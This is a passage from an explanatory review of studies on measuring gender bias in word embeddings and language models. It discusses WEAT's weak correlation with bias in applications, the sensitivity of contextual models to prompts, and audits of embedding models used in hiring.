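| Threat and danger | Pay, by US region | 0.51 | the gap is larger |
| Crime | Women in state legislatures, by US region | 0.42 | fewer women hold seats |

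As a control, Friedman and colleagues ran the same comparison with four lists of random words. R² never exceeded 0.09 for the 18 international statistics or 0.08 for the five American ones. The strongest results are therefore unlikely to come from a shift of all words toward one gender, which rare pronouns might cause.

The random lists also cast doubt on the weaker results. With 99 countries, an R² of 0.04 would normally count as statistically significant. Of the 72 international comparisons with random words, 18 reached at least 0.05, when chance should produce about four at most. This may be partly because the statistics are related to one another. The method may also contribute, because the program could use a fifth of the countries to pick the most useful words from a list and then test those words on all the countries, including that fifth. The many values below about 0.1 in the themed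 lists are therefore best ignored.

The strength of a link also depends on the training method. When the researchers selected words automatically using all the regions, the R² between threat words and the pay gap was 0.61 with skip-gram but 0.30 with GloVe. They used word2vec for their other experiments because it gave the strongest links.

A link of this kind need not involve attitudes. The government list contains "minister" and "parliament", and in a country with many female ministers, people will write "she" near those words just by reporting the news.

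### Bias in applications

Many researchers who try to debias embeddings assume that a lower bias score will make the programs that use those embeddings fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found no earlier study that had confirmed this, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

One application was coreference resolution, in which a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences included "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". A program without gender bias should link the pronoun to the physician equally often in both. The other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where the researchers compared performance on tweets aimed at different groups.

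The researchers needed embeddings with many levels of bias, so they both reduced and increased it. One method removed some sentences that fitted or contradicted the stereotype from the training text. The other moved word vectors closer together or farther apart after training. The researchers avoided hard debiasing because it leaves a word with the same neighbours, and they expected it to change the WEAT score without changing how a program behaves.

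WEAT did not reliably predict bias in either application. WEAT scores correlated moderately with bias in coreference for word2vec vectors, but not for fastText vectors. For hate speech, correlations were absent or negative in most conditions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to test applications directly, but accepted WEAT as a way to describe bias in human texts.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that earlier comparisons of bias in embeddings and applications often measured different stereotypes in each. For example, a WEAT test about mathematics and the arts has no obvious bearing on whether a program treats physicians as men. They repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings and took the words for WEAT from the applications' test data.

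| Words used for WEAT | Correlation with gender bias in coreference | Correlation with gender bias in hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| From the application's data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

For coreference, the reply convincingly makes its main point that the choice of words can decide whether a correlation appears at all. But the experiment's design also favours WEAT, because Katô and Miyao altered the vectors using an expanded version of the same occupation lists that they then measured, while for the standard lists they altered different words. The high correlations show that moving occupation words relative to gendered words changes how a program treats those occupations, but not that small natural differences between two unaltered embeddings would predict which one leads to a fairer program.

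For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the position of single words matters less than in coreference.

A WEAT score of zero here means that the occupations' average distances to associated and opposite pronouns are equal. With embeddings that scored zero, the coreference program still performed better on stereotyped sentences than on the others, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gap may come from the text used to train the coreference program rather than from the vectors, but a developer who relied on the score would have missed the bias either way.

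*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same dependence on data for a language model, using a different bias measure. An earlier study had reported that this measure correlated strongly with bias in applications when both used the same dataset. When the 2022 paper calculated the measure from a different dataset, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in application bias. The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly treat "bias" as a family of context-dependent measurements rather than a single quantity.

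### Early tests of contextual models

To get a vector for "nurse" from a language model such as BERT or GPT-2, a researcher has to supply a sentence, choose which of the model's internal vectors to use, and decide how to handle words that the model splits into pieces. Each choice can change the bias score.

*Mind Your Bias* (2022) repeated four WEAT-like methods on models including ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Some conflicting results in the literature came from programming errors. One widely copied program for ELMo retrieved vectors for characters instead of words. In a test of stereotypes about African American women, restoring "fried-chicken", which an earlier study had shortened to "chicken", and making similar changes appears to have reversed the sign of the score for GPT-2. With one method, which compares whole sentences, only the harmless association between flowers and pleasantness was significant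 in all five models.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, raw distances are almost useless. Wolfe and colleagues found average similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 between all the word groups they report for it. Male and female names both had a similarity of 0.98 to career words and 0.97 to family words. All the vectors point in nearly the same direction, often because a few of their numbers are very large, so the similarities can't differ as much as the 0.6 and 0.9 in the Reddit embedding. Similarities in the largest GPT-2 model varied more.

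The phrase around a word can reverse the measured bias. In CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, adding "a picture that brings to mind" before each word changed a score for racial bias from 1.05 to −1.20.

### Can context override a stereotype?

A model that processes the whole sentence could in principle correct a stereotype, because "she" in "she is a plumber" indicates the plumber's gender. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this with a small Dutch BERT trained from scratch on 508 books (about 26 million words). They trained a classifier on gendered words in context to find a gender direction. They then measured where the job titles from 5,148 short sentences fell along that direction, and counted a title as correct if it fell on the side that matched the gender of the sentence's subject.

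| Sentence | Job title without a female ending | Job title with a female ending |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a job done mostly by men | 93% | – |
| Man in a job done mostly by women | 40% | – |
| Woman in a job done mostly by women | 60% | 97% |
| Woman in a job done mostly by men | 9% | 83% |

The last row shows that even when a sentence stated that a woman was, say, a director, the unmarked title nearly always stayed on the male side. A general lean toward men can't fully explain this, since the titles of men in jobs done mostly by women usually fell on the female side.

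The model may still have responded to the subject, because the test counts only which side of zero a title's score is on. If "director" scored 0.8 after "the man is a" and 0.3 after "the woman is a", the subject would have moved the score a long way in the right direction, but the second sentence would still count as an error. The published formula also leaves out the constant that sets the classifier's boundary, so zero may not be the right dividing line. Comparing each title's scores after a male and a female subject would avoid both problems, for the same reason that pairing helps with fixed vectors. The model was also trained on only 26 million words of Dutch, so its results are poor evidence about the large models of 2026.

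### Embedding models for hiring

Newer embedding models turn a whole text, such as a CV, into one vector. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) audited six models of the kind recruiters use to match candidates with jobs. One test used 99,000 short biographies from 28 professions. Yadav calculated the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession and treated lower similarity as more bias.

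An initial analysis compared up to 290 million pairs of biographies per profession and gave a p-value of about zero for a difference of only 0.0046 between two models. The pairs weren't independent, because each biography appeared in thousands of them. Yadav replaced this test with one that uses the 28 professions as the units of analysis. The 350 pairs of gendered terms and occupations in the 2024 study have the same problem on a much smaller scale.

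Extra training in which one model learns to imitate another still had a large effect under the better test. It lowered the average similarity from 0.776 to about 0.59, with a p-value below 10⁻⁸. An exact test on 28 professions can give such a small p-value only if every profession moved in the same direction. A change in the overall geometry of the vectors would produce that pattern. The result was also unstable, and in some cases reversed, when Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the main directions of variation.

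The similarity between men's and women's biographies has the same problem as the MAC score. It falls whenever a model spreads all biographies farther apart, even if gender plays no part. Comparing it with the similarity between two men's or two women's biographies in the same profession would show whether gender contributes to the fall. Yadav concedes that the biographies alone are not conclusive and relies partly on a second test, which compares stereotyped with anti-stereotyped sentences and showed more bias in some categories.

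Chen and colleagues' 2026 study of language models used GloVe's fixed word vectors to check the gender labels of its stereotyped concepts. This check only requires the vectors to show correctly whether each concept leans male or female, not how strongly. That direction can change with the pair of gendered words used, so using several pairs is safer than using one.
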